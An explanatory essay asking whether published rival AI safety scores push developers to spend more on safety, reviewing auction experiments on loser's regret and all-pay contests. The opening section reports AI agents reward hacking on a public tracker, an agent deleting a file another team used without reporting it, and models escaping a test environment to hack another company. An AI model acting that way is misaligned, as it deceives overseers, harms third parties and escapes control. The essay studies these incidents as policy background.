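# Publishing rivals' AI evaluation results: loser's regret and developers' investment in safety

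## Why might learning a rival's results change what a developer spends on safety?

The companies that build the most advanced AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compete with one another while each decides how much to spend on making its models safe. Outside organisations now test many of these models and publish the scores, so a developer can compare its scores with its rivals'. Economists have studied a similar situation in auctions. Some argue that a bidder who knows she will learn the winning bid if she loses will bid more to avoid loser's regret, the feeling of finding out that a slightly higher bid would have won at a profit. It is an open question whether publishing test results could affect developers' spending on safety in the same way, or in some other way.

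OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, and Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon a day later. On Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website of safety test scores, the OpenAI model cheated in 0.8% of runs and the Google model in 8.0%. The test measures reward hacking, in which an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent told to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

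Gray Swan launched the tracker on December 1, after both releases, so neither company was working under its rules at the time, but both will be for their next models. Gray Swan says it runs each new release through its tests and publishes every result. That amounts to a disclosure rule, meaning a rule known in advance about which results are published, to whom, when and in what detail. Suppose Google DeepMind is setting the budget for its next model and knows that if the model cheats more than OpenAI's, everyone will see both scores. It might spend more on preventing cheating than if the score stayed private. It might also conclude that OpenAI's lead is too large to close, or that customers don't care, and spend the money elsewhere.

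### What the tests measure and what safety costs

A safety result, such as the cheating rate, is the outcome of a test of how safely a model behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces another, a score for how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The score has to count both, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come top.

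A capability result is the outcome of a test of what a model can do, including dangerous things. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after internal tests of Astra, which was then unreleased, the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's safety policy required it to pause development if a model reached that level, until better safeguards were in place. A capability result can therefore lead the developer that obtains it to do more safety work. The same announcement could lead a rival to do less, because the rival has learned how far OpenAI has got.

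Safety investment here means money, computing power, staff and delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published later that month, gives an unusually full picture of all four. The company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Engineers had rebuilt training environments to isolate them better from the internet and from one another. New monitoring systems were using roughly 20% as much computing power as it took to run the models they monitored. Part of the background was a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports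 outside experts' estimate that the computing power used to investigate that hack alone cost between $4 million and $15 million.

Of these drawbacks, the harm from delay depends most on how close rivals are. A two-week delay matters little to a developer with nobody close behind it but may matter a great deal in a tight race.

### One small auction

A made-up auction can illustrate all the terms used in the argument about regret. Four people, A, B, C and D, submit sealed bids for an object worth $88 to A, $80 to B, $40 to C and $20 to D. Each knows her own value, but knows only that each of the others' values is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder gets the object and pays her own bid, and the others pay nothing.

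Bidding $80, her full value, would earn B nothing even if she won. A lower bid would earn her more if she won, but it would win less often. Suppose the other three each bid three-quarters of their value. Then a bid of $60 wins about 51% of the time and earns her $20 when it does, for an average gain of $10.24. A bid of $55 would earn her $9.86 on average, and a bid of $65 would earn her $9.76. Her best bid is $60, three-quarters of her value, and the same calculation works for the other three. This is the risk-neutral equilibrium, in which no bidder who cares only about expected money can gain by changing her own bid. *Auctions with Anticipated Regret* (Filiz and Ozbay, 2006) uses it as the benchmark for an experiment with four bidders. Here it gives bids of $66, $60, $30 and $15, so A wins and makes $22.

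In an all-pay auction, everyone pays her bid but only the highest bidder gets the object, so people bid less. For the same four people, the equilibrium bids drop to about $45, $31, $2 and 12 cents. A race between AI developers looks more like this auction than like the first-price one, because a company can't recover the year of salaries and computing power it spent on a model when a rival's model wins the customers.

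The auctioneer can also choose what to tell people afterwards, and can announce that choice before anyone bids. Four kinds of feedback matter for what follows. In the first-price version they look like this:

| Kind of feedback | What A, the winner, learns | What B, the runner-up, learns |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only feedback | She won | She lost |
| Loser feedback | She won | She lost, and the winning bid was $66 |
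| Winner feedback | She won, and the second-highest bid was $60 | She lost |
| Full disclosure | All four bids | All four bids |

Under loser feedback, B learns that a bid of $67 would have won her an object worth $80 to her. Her regret at missing that $13 gain is loser's regret. C gets the same news but feels no such regret, because the object is worth less than $66 to her. Under winner feedback, A may feel winner's regret when she learns that she paid $66 and could have won with $61.

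The all-pay version adds regret at having paid. B has spent $31 and won nothing, so she wishes she had bid zero. *Rent Seeking with Regretful Agents* (Hyndman, Ozbay and Sujarittanonta, 2012) points out that every loser in such an auction has this regret, whether or not she learns the winning bid. If she does learn it, and it was a price she could have afforded, she may also regret not having bid more. Once B hears that A won with $45, she has reason for both regrets, because a bid of $46 would have won her an object worth $80. It is not obvious which regret would affect her bid more if she anticipated both.

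### How disclosure could reach the safety budget

In a single auction, the kind of feedback should make no difference to bidders who care only about money. *Does Anticipated Regret Really Matter?* (Katuščák, Michelucci and Zajíček, 2013) gives this as the standard prediction. B's profit depends on the bids, and she gets the feedback about them when she can no longer change hers.

Anticipated regret is one reason that prediction might fail. B imagines losing and hearing that the winning bid was $66, dislikes the idea, and bids higher to make it less likely. She can only do this if she knows before bidding that she will be told, so the disclosure rule can change her bid in a way that a surprise leak can't. Filiz Ozbay and Ozbay (2007), the published version of the 2006 draft, found that bidders bid more under loser feedback, though Katuščák and colleagues later found no such effect. A developer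 that behaved like B would raise its safety budget before the test, without having seen any rival's score.

Disclosure can also affect spending without any regret, by giving competitors better information about how close the race is. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025) models a two-stage all-pay auction in which the organiser commits beforehand to how much the players will learn about the first-stage bids. The organiser may reveal nothing, the exact bids, or only whether each player has reached some cutoff. If the four all-pay bids above were the first stage of such a contest and the organiser revealed them, B would learn that she trails A by about $14. She can't recover the $31 she has bid, but another $15 could win her an object worth $80 to her if A bids no more, so she has good reason to continue. D would learn that she trails by almost $45, and she should give up because the object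 is worth only $20 to her.

Whether this would raise or lower safety investment depends on what the developers compete on. If better safety scores win customers, a narrow gap is a reason to spend more on safety. If capability wins customers, the quickest way for the developer in B's position to catch up may be to skip some safety work.

Learning a rival's results might also let a developer respond to what the rival does. Some safety measures, especially delay, put a developer at much less of a disadvantage if its competitors take them too. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff in September 2026 about coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival labs. A month earlier, according to Forlini, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for tools to coordinate the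 pace of development across labs and countries. A developer is unlikely to hold back for long if it can't check whether its rivals are keeping their promises. *To regulate or not* (2019), a mathematical model of an AI race, includes a conditional strategy as well as always-safe and always-unsafe ones. A developer following the conditional strategy begins safely and switches to unsafe development after meeting a rival that develops unsafely. It can do this only if it can observe the rival. Test results would help only so far as they reflect how the rival actually behaves.

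Timing may help distinguish these routes. Anticipated regret should change spending as soon as developers believe that results will be published, while learning that the race is close, or that a rival has cut corners, can do so only after publication.

Customers and regulators may also act on published results. Artificial Analysis wants its index to help users and decision-makers choose between models, so a developer with a poor score could lose sales. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), larger fines for safety accidents can increase what companies invest in safety. Under a disclosure rule, a developer worried about losing a contract or being fined would have reason to spend more on safety even if nobody in the company thought about having narrowly lost to a competitor. If safety budgets rose after a new index appeared, these motives would have to be ruled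 out before attributing the rise to loser's regret.

### Where the analogy is weak

The analogy between auctions and AI developers is loose in several places. B knows what the object is worth to her, sees the winning bid in dollars, and can work out that $67 would have been enough. Google DeepMind sees 8.0% beside 0.8%. Those figures do not show what closing the gap would have cost or whether it would have paid off, and without some idea of both it is hard to say that the company lost "at an affordable price". The best safety score also does not automatically win anything, as the highest bid wins the object. A company's budget comes out of negotiations among many people, so the regret of a single student in a laboratory may be a poor guide to it.

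A developer that feared an embarrassing comparison could also spend more and improve its published score without making its model safer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that when companies report results on alignment benchmarks (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend), it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Auction bids don't have this problem, because a bid isn't a measurement of something else. Many models also have no published score to compare. Nine leading Chinese developers had published a safety result for only 31 of 857 releases, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

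No study appears to have tested directly whether AI developers who expect to see a rival's results spend more on safety to avoid loser's regret. In the closest work, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* uses a model to derive the effects of regulation and market incentives, while the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* analyses public evidence of how companies have responded to outside evaluations. The second is closer to real developers, but neither tests the effect of regret. The question was unsettled even for ordinary markets when Katuščák and colleagues wrote that the possibility of feedback working outside auctions "calls for further empirical evidence".

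## Does revealing the winning bid make bidders in a first-price auction bid more?

Since 1980, experimenters have repeatedly found that people in laboratory first-price auctions bid above the risk-neutral equilibrium. The most widely accepted explanation has been risk aversion, since a cautious bidder will give up some profit to make winning more likely. Filiz and Ozbay proposed loser's regret as an alternative, which fits the fact that experimenters usually announced the winning bid after each auction. If this explanation is right, an auctioneer could raise bids for free by promising to announce the winning bid.

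### How regret changes the best bid

In Filiz and Ozbay's model, a winner's payoff is her value minus her bid, as usual. A loser's payoff is −g(v − w), where v is her value, w is the winning bid, and the function g measures how much she minds the profit she missed. If the winning bid was at or above her value, she missed no profit and g is zero. Otherwise g stays the same or rises as the missed profit grows.

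The simplest version is g(x) = αx. With α = 0 she feels no regret, and with α = 1 missing a dollar of profit feels as bad as losing a dollar. In the auction from the previous section, B had a value of $80 and lost to a bid of $66, so she missed $14 of profit. If her α were 1.23, the figure Filiz and Ozbay estimated from their experiment, missing that $14 would feel as bad as losing about $17.

To find the equilibrium, suppose all four bidders follow the same rule b(v), with higher bids for higher values, and that each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. A bidder with value v wins if all three of her rivals have lower values, which happens with probability (v/100)³. Now let her raise her bid very slightly, to the bid of someone with a slightly higher value. Leaving out a common factor, this changes her average payoff in three ways:

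- She wins in a few cases where she would have narrowly lost, and earns v − b in each. This is worth 3v²(v − b).
- In those same cases she avoids regret, which is worth another 3v²α(v − b).
- She pays more in all the cases where she would have won anyway. This costs v³b′, where b′ is the rate at which bids rise with value.

In equilibrium the gains equal the cost, so 3(1 + α)(v − b) = vb′. If everyone bids a fixed share k of her value, this becomes 3(1 + α)(1 − k) = k, and solving for k gives

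b = (3 + 3α)/(4 + 3α) × v.

Without regret, the bid is 0.75v, as before. It rises to about 0.86v when α = 1 and 0.87v when α = 1.23, and it approaches v as α grows without limit. In the earlier auction, an α of 1.23 would raise the four bids from $66, $60, $30 and $15 to about $77, $70, $35 and $17. A would still win, but her profit would fall from $22 to about $11, and the seller would get the difference. Filiz and Ozbay prove that loser's regret never lowers the equilibrium bid, for any number of bidders and any g of this kind.

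Regret in this model has the same effect as extra competition. With n rivals and no regret, the equilibrium bid is n/(n + 1) of the bidder's value, and the formula above is the same expression with 3(1 + α) in place of n. At α = 1.23, each bidder bids as if she had nearly seven rivals instead of three.

It also has the same effect as risk aversion. In the standard model of risk-averse bidders, each of four people bids 3/(3 + r) of her value, where r is 1 for someone indifferent to risk and smaller for someone more cautious. Setting r = 1/(1 + α) gives exactly the regret formula, so high bids alone aren't evidence of regret. But a person's attitude to risk shouldn't depend on what the auctioneer plans to reveal afterwards, so an experimenter can try to separate the two explanations by changing only the feedback.

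Winner's regret lowers bids. The winner's payoff becomes v − b − h(b − s), where s is the second-highest bid and h measures her regret at overpaying. With h(x) = βx and no loser's regret, the same steps give a bid of 3v/(4 + β). If β = 1, B would bid $48 instead of $60, because whenever she wins, each extra dollar she bids lowers her payoff by two dollars, one in payment and one in regret.

If bidders feel both regrets, they bid (3 + 3α)/(4 + 3α + β) of their value. When α and β are equal, this is 0.75, the same as without regret. So under full disclosure, even bidders who feel a lot of regret might bid no more than they would without it, depending on whether they mind a missed profit more than an overpayment.

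### Why regret alone is not enough

Katuščák and colleagues point out in their 2013 working paper that regret alone doesn't imply that bidders will bid more if they know they will hear the winning bid.

Suppose B bids $60 and the other three bid three-quarters of their values. She loses about 49% of the time, and the winning bid is then between $60 and $75. If the auctioneer announces it, B will find out that she missed a profit of between $5 and $20, about $12 on average. If the auctioneer tells her only that she lost, she can still work out that she missed about $12 on average. So when she chooses her bid, she expects the same regret under both rules, and knowing that the winning bid will be announced gives her no reason to bid more.

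The promise matters only if it changes how much weight she gives to regret. Under what Katuščák and colleagues call the salience assumption, knowing that she will hear the winning bid makes B care more about regret relative to money while she is deciding. Filiz and Ozbay's model uses a strong version of this assumption, in which a loser who doesn't learn the winning bid feels no regret, so α is zero under outcome-only feedback and positive under loser feedback. They take this from the economist David Bell's theory of regret, in which people regret a choice only if they find out how the alternative would have turned out.

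That may be too strong. Someone who hears only that she lost can still wonder whether a few more dollars would have won, and hearing the winning bid can be a relief if it was far above hers. When Katuščák and colleagues asked students in Prague to rate from 1 to 9 the regret they would feel after losing, the average was 4.53 for those who would learn only that they had lost. For those who would learn the winning bid, it was 5.49 after a narrow loss and 3.95 after a wide one. Loser feedback made the expected regret depend on the margin, but these figures don't clearly show that it raised the regret a bidder should expect overall.

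### The experiment in New York

Filiz and Ozbay tested the prediction on 96 New York University undergraduates in groups of four. Before the bidding, they told 28 students that they would get outcome-only feedback, 32 that they would get winner feedback and 36 that they would get loser feedback. Each group bid in only one auction, so nobody could be reacting to an earlier loss.

A single auction normally yields only one bid per person, which is too little to show how bids depend on values. The experimenters therefore gave each student a list of ten possible values between 0 and 100 and asked for a bid for each. A card drawn at the end determined which value and bid counted. Each experimental dollar of profit was worth 50 cents.

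Students bid about 79% of their value under outcome-only feedback, 77% under winner feedback and 87% under loser feedback. The increase from 79% to 87% is about as large as the effect of adding two bidders in the risk-neutral equilibrium. Under winner feedback, 31% of students bid less than 70% of their value on average, compared with 5% under loser feedback.

After collecting the bids, but before announcing any results, the experimenters asked the students how strongly they would feel various emotions. On a scale from 1 to 9, the average rating for regret was 6.19 among students asked to imagine losing and learning the winning bid, and 3.89 among those asked to imagine losing and learning nothing more. Students asked to imagine winning at an unnecessarily high price gave an average rating of only 2.69, which may be why winner feedback didn't lower bids. Under loser feedback, students who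 expected more regret also tended to bid more, with a correlation of 0.33. But they answered after bidding, so some may have been describing feelings caused by the bidding itself.

The model fits less well with the bids of students under outcome-only feedback, who bid 79% of their value when the equilibrium without regret is 75%. Filiz and Ozbay suggest that these students may also have anticipated regret, based on what they expected the winning bid to be. But if bidders can feel regret without learning the winning bid, feedback can affect bids only by changing how much weight they give regret. In the formula, a bid of 79% corresponds to an α of about 0.25, so a page of instructions would have had to increase that weight about fivefold.

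John Kagel and Dan Levin, who surveyed the experimental literature on auctions, called the statistical significance of the New York results suspect. A later reanalysis partly addressed this concern by accounting for the fact that ten bids from one student are not independent observations. It still found a difference of 0.093 of value between loser and outcome-only feedback. If feedback had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about three times in a thousand.

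### The experiments in Prague

That reanalysis comes from Katuščák, Michelucci and Zajíček (2015), in *Does feedback really matter in one-shot first-price auctions?*, who also ran new experiments with 624 students in Prague. They used four designs, all with a single auction:

- In the simplest design, one student bid against a computer whose bid was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so the student didn't have to guess how another person would react to the feedback.
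- In the two-person design, the computer gave way to another student.
- The four-person design kept the same procedure with four students.
- The replication copied the New York experiment, with its short instructions, its paper forms and its list of ten values.

The table gives average bids as a share of value, using the reanalysed figures for New York. The last column shows the effect of loser feedback compared with outcome-only feedback, with its standard error in brackets. An effect smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

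| Design | Outcome-only feedback | Loser feedback | Winner feedback | Effect of loser feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, four students | 0.790 | 0.883 | 0.768 | +0.093 (0.031) |
| Prague, one student and a computer | 0.706 | 0.691 | 0.711 | −0.015 (0.019) |
| Prague, two students | 0.688 | 0.678 | 0.690 | −0.010 (0.019) |
| Prague, four students | 0.756 | 0.785 | not tested | +0.029 (0.026) |
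| Prague, replication | 0.807 | 0.812 | not tested | +0.005 (0.033) |

None of the Prague effects is statistically significant, and two have the wrong sign. A failed replication means little if the experiment was too small to detect the effect, so Katuščák and colleagues calculated how likely their experiments were to detect it. If the true effect were 0.093 and students varied as much as they did in New York, an experiment with 96 students, the number in each of the four-person experiments in Prague, would detect it about 96% of the time. With the variation among the Prague students instead, the chance was 95% in the ordinary four-person design and 80% in the replication.

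This is strong evidence against an effect as large as the original one, at least among students like these, but weaker evidence against a small effect. Combining the two four-person experiments, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an estimate of about 0.02, and the data are compatible with values from about −0.02 to 0.06. Loser feedback might therefore raise a bid on an $80 object by a dollar or two, or not at all.

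It is not clear why the New York students behaved differently. The Prague experimenters paid more, about $1.30 for each unit of profit in the four-person auctions, compared with 50 cents in New York. They had equal numbers of men and women in each session and used the same sets of values under each kind of feedback, which should have made their estimates less noisy. Most of their students were studying economics or business, and about half already had a degree, but the experimenters found no consistent effect when they looked separately at undergraduates, more advanced students, economists and non-economists. They could not test whether living in New York rather than Prague makes a difference. They also cite a 2013 experiment by Ratan that found no effect when one person bid against three computers.

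Students in New York expected much more regret if they were going to learn the winning bid, rating it 6.19 compared with 3.89. In the Prague replication, the ratings were almost the same, at 4.08 and 4.02. If the promise of feedback didn't make the Prague students expect more regret, then under the theory they had no reason to bid more. So the replication may not refute the idea that people bid to avoid regret, but it suggests that announcing a disclosure rule doesn't reliably make them anticipate regret.

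Other Prague data give the regret theory less support. The students who expected the most regret did not bid more than the others, unlike in New York. In the ordinary four-person auction, the experimenters asked about regret again after announcing the results, and losers rated theirs at 3.50 on average whether or not they had learned the winning bid. They rated their disappointment at more than 5. Katuščák and colleagues treat these ratings as only suggestive, because students had no financial reason to answer carefully and may have used the scale differently from one another.

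People also bid too much when they know they won't learn the winning bid, so regret over learning it can't be the reason. Against the single computer, a student interested only in money should bid half her value, but students who knew they would learn only the outcome bid about 71% of theirs.

### What happens when people bid again and again

Results differ in repeated auctions. Neugebauer and Selten (2002), in *Individual Behavior of First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, had 174 students in Bari, Italy, bid in 100 auctions each. The object was always worth 100 to the student, and the rivals were computers whose bids were equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. One group of students received outcome-only feedback, another received loser feedback, and a third received both loser and winner feedback, so they learned the highest rival bid every time.

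In the first auction, feedback made no significant difference. Over all 100 auctions, the average bids were as follows:

| Number of bidders | Risk-neutral equilibrium | Outcome-only feedback | Loser feedback | Loser and winner feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7 | 70.2 | 73.7 | 69.6 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 77.9 | 73.7 |
| 5 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 85.8 | 74.3 |
| 6 | 83.3 | 80.3 | 88.2 | 85.0 |
| 9 | 88.9 | 81.2 | 89.7 | 86.3 |

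Bids were highest under loser feedback for every number of bidders, although the differences were statistically significant only with five or more. Three-quarters of the students under loser feedback bid above the equilibrium on average, compared with 41% under outcome-only feedback. Adding winner feedback lowered bids, as the regret formula would predict for bidders who mind overpaying about as much as missing out.

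Neugebauer and Perote, in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, found a similar rise among people bidding against one another. They split 28 students at the University of York into groups of seven and ran 100 rounds, the first 50 without feedback and the last 50 with the winning bid announced after each round. An extra dollar of value raised a student's bid by about 87 cents in the first half and 93 cents in the second. The share of students who bid above the equilibrium on average rose from 32% to 71%.

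In round 51 of the York experiment, before the students had seen any winning bid, they still bid slightly below the equilibrium on average. Overbidding became the norm from round 52, after a single announcement. However, the experiment had no comparison group that bid for 100 rounds without feedback, and bids had already been drifting up from their low start in the first 22 rounds. Practice may therefore explain some of the difference between the two halves, though it would not easily explain such a sudden change on its own.

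In *A Direct Test of Risk Aversion and Regret*, Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok report that feedback also had the effects regret theory predicts in their 2008 experiment, in which people bid against computers in many auctions. Loser feedback raised bids, winner feedback lowered them, and the effect persisted over time. Katuščák and colleagues note that winner feedback had the smaller effect.

Two other studies often cited in this debate tested the effect of revealing the losing bids as well as the winning one. In *Information and conspiracy in sealed bid auctions* (Isaac and Walker, 1985), groups told only the winning bid made higher bids than groups told every bid. *Impulse Balance Equilibrium and Feedback in First Price Auctions* (Ockenfels and Selten, 2002) also found that revealing the losing bids lowered the seller's revenue. The experiments don't show what happens when an auctioneer starts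 to announce the winning bid, because every group learned it.

Some first-round evidence does suggest that revealing the winning bid raises bids. Katuščák and colleagues point out that in the graphs from Isaac and Walker and from Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok, bids already look highest under loser feedback in the first round. Neither pair reported a statistical test of that difference. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok also told losers explicitly how much money they had missed, which is a stronger prompt than the winning bid alone.

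### Regret before the bid or after the loss

The New York result depends on a student imagining regret she has not yet felt in that kind of auction and bidding more to avoid it. In a repeated auction, she can bid more for a simpler reason, which is that she lost the last round and saw that bidding five more would have won it.

Neugebauer and Selten explain their results with this kind of adjustment, which they call learning direction theory. They compare it to an archer who misses a tree trunk to the right and then aims further left. A bidder who has just lost tends to raise her bid, and one who has just won tends to lower it in case she overpaid. Bidders can adjust this way without foreseeing regret, and perhaps without feeling any.

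It explains why loser feedback in particular pushes bids up. A loser who hears the winning bid knows what would have been enough to win, but a winner who hears nothing more can't tell whether she could have paid less. In Bari, students under loser feedback raised their bids after 65% of losses and lowered them after 59% of wins. Both figures were 60% under outcome-only feedback, and they were 62% and 63% when students always learned the highest rival bid. Loser feedback was the only condition in which students raised their bids after losses at a higher rate than they lowered them after wins.

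Some of this pattern would appear even if people bid at random, because a high bid is more likely to win and the next random bid is likely to be lower. Neugebauer and Selten allowed for this by shuffling the order of the computers' bids 1,000 times and checking how often each student's changes would have fitted the theory by chance. For 92% of the students, the real changes fitted it better than the shuffled ones.

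The students in Bari also knew from the start how the computers chose their bids, so any response to the winning bid could not have come from learning how tough the competition was. The students in York faced real people, so they may have raised their bids partly because they learned that the competition was tougher than they had thought.

The students also didn't lose much by overreacting. With five bidders, someone who always bid 85.8, the average under loser feedback, would earn about 7.7 per auction, while the best possible bid, 80, would earn about 8.2. A 6% loss is hard for a student to notice when luck causes most of the variation in her earnings.

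Neugebauer and Selten also tried to predict where bids would settle. In their calculation, a bidder stops adjusting her bid when losses push it up as much as wins push it down. Under loser or outcome-only feedback, this happens when λbⁿ = 1 − bⁿ, where b is her bid as a share of 100, n is the number of rivals and λ is the weight of a win relative to a loss. With three rivals, their estimates of λ imply that bids settle at 79.2 under loser feedback and 71.5 under outcome-only feedback. But the evidence supports the direction of the adjustment better than its size, because they estimated λ from the bids they were trying to explain and had no explanation for why students under outcome-only feedback gave so much more weight to wins.

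The two accounts can be reconciled if, as Katuščák and colleagues suggest in their 2013 paper, bidders learn from a few painful losses how regret feels and then anticipate it in later rounds. An experimenter could test this by letting people bid for 50 rounds under loser feedback and then telling them that the winning bid will no longer be announced. Their bids should fall at once if they had been bidding high to avoid hearing bad news, but drift down slowly if they had only been adjusting after each loss.

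The Prague data contain a rough test of the same idea. Of the 624 students, 333 had bid in an auction outside the laboratory, so they might already have felt loser's regret. Loser feedback didn't raise their bids either. But many of those auctions probably worked differently, and some may have been long before, so the result is weak evidence about people who have just lost several times under the same rules.

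The evidence that people bid more just because they expect to see the winning bid if they lose therefore comes mainly from the 64 New York students who received outcome-only or loser feedback, and larger experiments have failed to reproduce the effect. Several experiments, including two in which the rivals were computers, support the claim that people raise their bids after losing and seeing the winning bid, although this may be due more to simple adjustment than to regret.

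If AI developers behaved like these bidders, announcing a new safety index would barely change their safety budgets. Any change would come after a developer had seen a rival score better, perhaps several times. The students in Bari completed 100 auctions in under an hour, while a developer that released four major models a year would take 25 years to reach 100 releases. The York students, however, needed only one announcement to change their bids.

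Unlike a developer, though, none of these students had to pay for a losing bid.

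## What changes when the losers have to pay as well?

As in an all-pay auction, the losers of a race to develop something don't get their money back. Hyndman and colleagues cite the Ansari X Prize, which offered $10 million for a craft that could fly above 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. One team won in 2004, after the 26 competing teams had spent more than $100 million in total.

Spending on safety is mostly like this too. If a developer delays a model by two weeks to fix a safety problem and a rival's model still scores better, the developer can't recover the two weeks. But safety spending can still benefit a developer that comes second, because its model may cause fewer accidents and it may be able to reuse its monitoring tools. The developer may therefore regret the spending less than a bidder regrets a losing bid.

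### A model with two regrets

Hyndman and colleagues model an all-pay auction with two bidders. A bidder who values the object at v and wins with a bid of b gets v − b. If she loses, she is out of pocket by b, and regret can make this feel worse in two ways:

- Regret at having paid costs her βb, where β measures how much she minds having spent money for nothing.
- Loser's regret costs her γ(v − w), where w is the winning bid and γ measures how much she minds the profit she missed. She feels it only if w was below v and the auctioneer told her what w was.

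In the all-pay auction described earlier, B valued the object at $80, bid $31 and lost to A's bid of $45. If β and γ are both 1, she has lost $31, feels another $31 of regret at having paid, and feels $35 of loser's regret, which together are as bad as losing $97. If she had learned only that she lost, it would have been as bad as losing $62. A bid just above $45 would have turned her $31 loss into a gain of almost $35. That would have left her about $66 better off, which matches the sum of the two regrets, so the model doesn't count one mistake twice.

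Regret at having paid makes a bidder want to bid less, and loser's regret makes her want to bid more. In this model, disclosure adds only loser's regret, which always raises the equilibrium bid, so the effect of disclosure doesn't depend on which regret is stronger.

To see by how much, suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 could stand for $100. A bidder with value v then wins with probability v. If she raises her bid slightly, she wins in a few cases where she would have narrowly lost. In each of these she gains the object and avoids both regrets, which is worth v + βb + γ(v − b). The cost is that she pays the increase every time, and also regrets it whenever she loses, which happens with probability 1 − v. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

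v + βb + γ(v − b) = b′[1 + β(1 − v)],

where b′ is again the rate at which bids rise with value.

Without regret, this equation becomes v = b′, so the equilibrium bid is v²/2. With regret at having paid but no loser's regret, the bid is v²/(2 + 2β(1 − v)). When β and γ are both 1, the terms in b cancel, and the bid is 4 ln(2/(2 − v)) − 2v. The table gives the bids for three values.

| Value | No regret | Winning bid hidden, β = 1 | Winning bid revealed, β = γ = 1 |
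|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.151 |
| 0.8 | 0.320 | 0.267 | 0.443 |

On the dollar scale, a bidder with a value of $50 would bid $12.50 if she felt no regret. With regret, she would bid about $8.30 if she will not hear the winning bid and about $15.10 if she will. Her bid can end up above $12.50 even if loser's regret is weaker than regret at having paid. With β at 1, a γ of about 0.6 is enough.

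Like Filiz and Ozbay, Hyndman and colleagues assume that a bidder can't regret missing a profit she never learns about. They acknowledge that without this assumption she would bid more even if the winning bid were hidden, so disclosing it would matter less or not at all.

The model also assumes that hearing the winning bid doesn't change how much a loser regrets having paid. That may be wrong for a bidder who never had much chance of winning. C bid $2 for an object worth $40 to her, and hearing that A bid $45 might make her feel more foolish for having bid anything. If she anticipated that feeling, disclosure would lower her bid.

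### The experiment in Maryland

Hyndman and colleagues tested the model on University of Maryland undergraduates, giving 62 of them loser feedback and the other 58 outcome-only feedback. After a practice round, each student took part in 20 auctions, with a new random opponent and a new value between 0 and 100 each time. Each student received $20 for taking part, plus 20 cents for each unit of profit or minus 20 cents for each unit of loss in one auction that the computer picked at the end.

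The two bids in an auction added up to 65.40 on average under loser feedback and 50.83 under outcome-only feedback, compared with about 33.33 in the risk-neutral equilibrium. Students bid zero 12.5% of the time under loser feedback and 24.4% under outcome-only feedback.

The next table divides the bids by the student's value. The equilibrium column is the average of the no-regret formula over each range.

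| Value | Equilibrium bid | Average bid, outcome-only | Average bid, loser feedback | Zero bids, outcome-only | Zero bids, loser feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 47.8% | 34.6% |
| 20–40 | 4.7 | 9.2 | 13.8 | 32.5% | 16.0% |
| 40–60 | 12.7 | 18.2 | 27.8 | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| 60–80 | 24.7 | 37.3 | 46.3 | 10.1% | 2.5% |
| 80–100 | 40.7 | 56.4 | 65.7 | 6.8% | 0.0% |

About half of the increase in the average bid came from students bidding something when they would otherwise have bid zero. Among students who did bid, Hyndman and colleagues found an effect only for values between 40 and 80. They argue that regret should matter most in this range, because someone with a low value is unlikely to lose at a price below her value, and someone with a high value expects to win.

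This explanation is reasonable, but their model predicts that the effect of disclosure grows with value, because a bidder with a high value has to bid more when the people just below her do. With the weights used earlier, revealing the winning bid adds about 7 units to the bid of someone with a value of 50 and about 22 units to the bid of someone with a value of 90. In the experiment, the effect on the average bid was between 9 and 10 units in each of the top three ranges. Among positive bids alone, the difference was 5.3 units for values above 80, only slightly less than the 5.9 units for values between 60 and 80. The effect therefore looks concentrated at middle values partly because of which differences reached statistical significance.

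The effect of feedback is large, but the experiment's 2,400 bids were not independent. Students in the same session kept meeting one another, so one aggressive bidder could affect everyone else. Hyndman and colleagues therefore compared session averages, with only four sessions for each kind of feedback. Each of the four sessions with loser feedback brought in more revenue than any of the four without it. If feedback made no difference, a separation this complete would occur by chance about three times in a hundred.

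A more serious problem for the regret theory is that people bid about 50% above the equilibrium under outcome-only feedback, when regret at having paid should have pushed their bids below it. Hyndman and colleagues think risk aversion is the best explanation, because it makes people with low values more cautious and people with high values more aggressive. That fits the many zero bids, but not the average bid of 4.0 among students with values below 20, for whom even the risk-neutral equilibrium bid is less than 1. The experiment doesn't show what else made people overbid.

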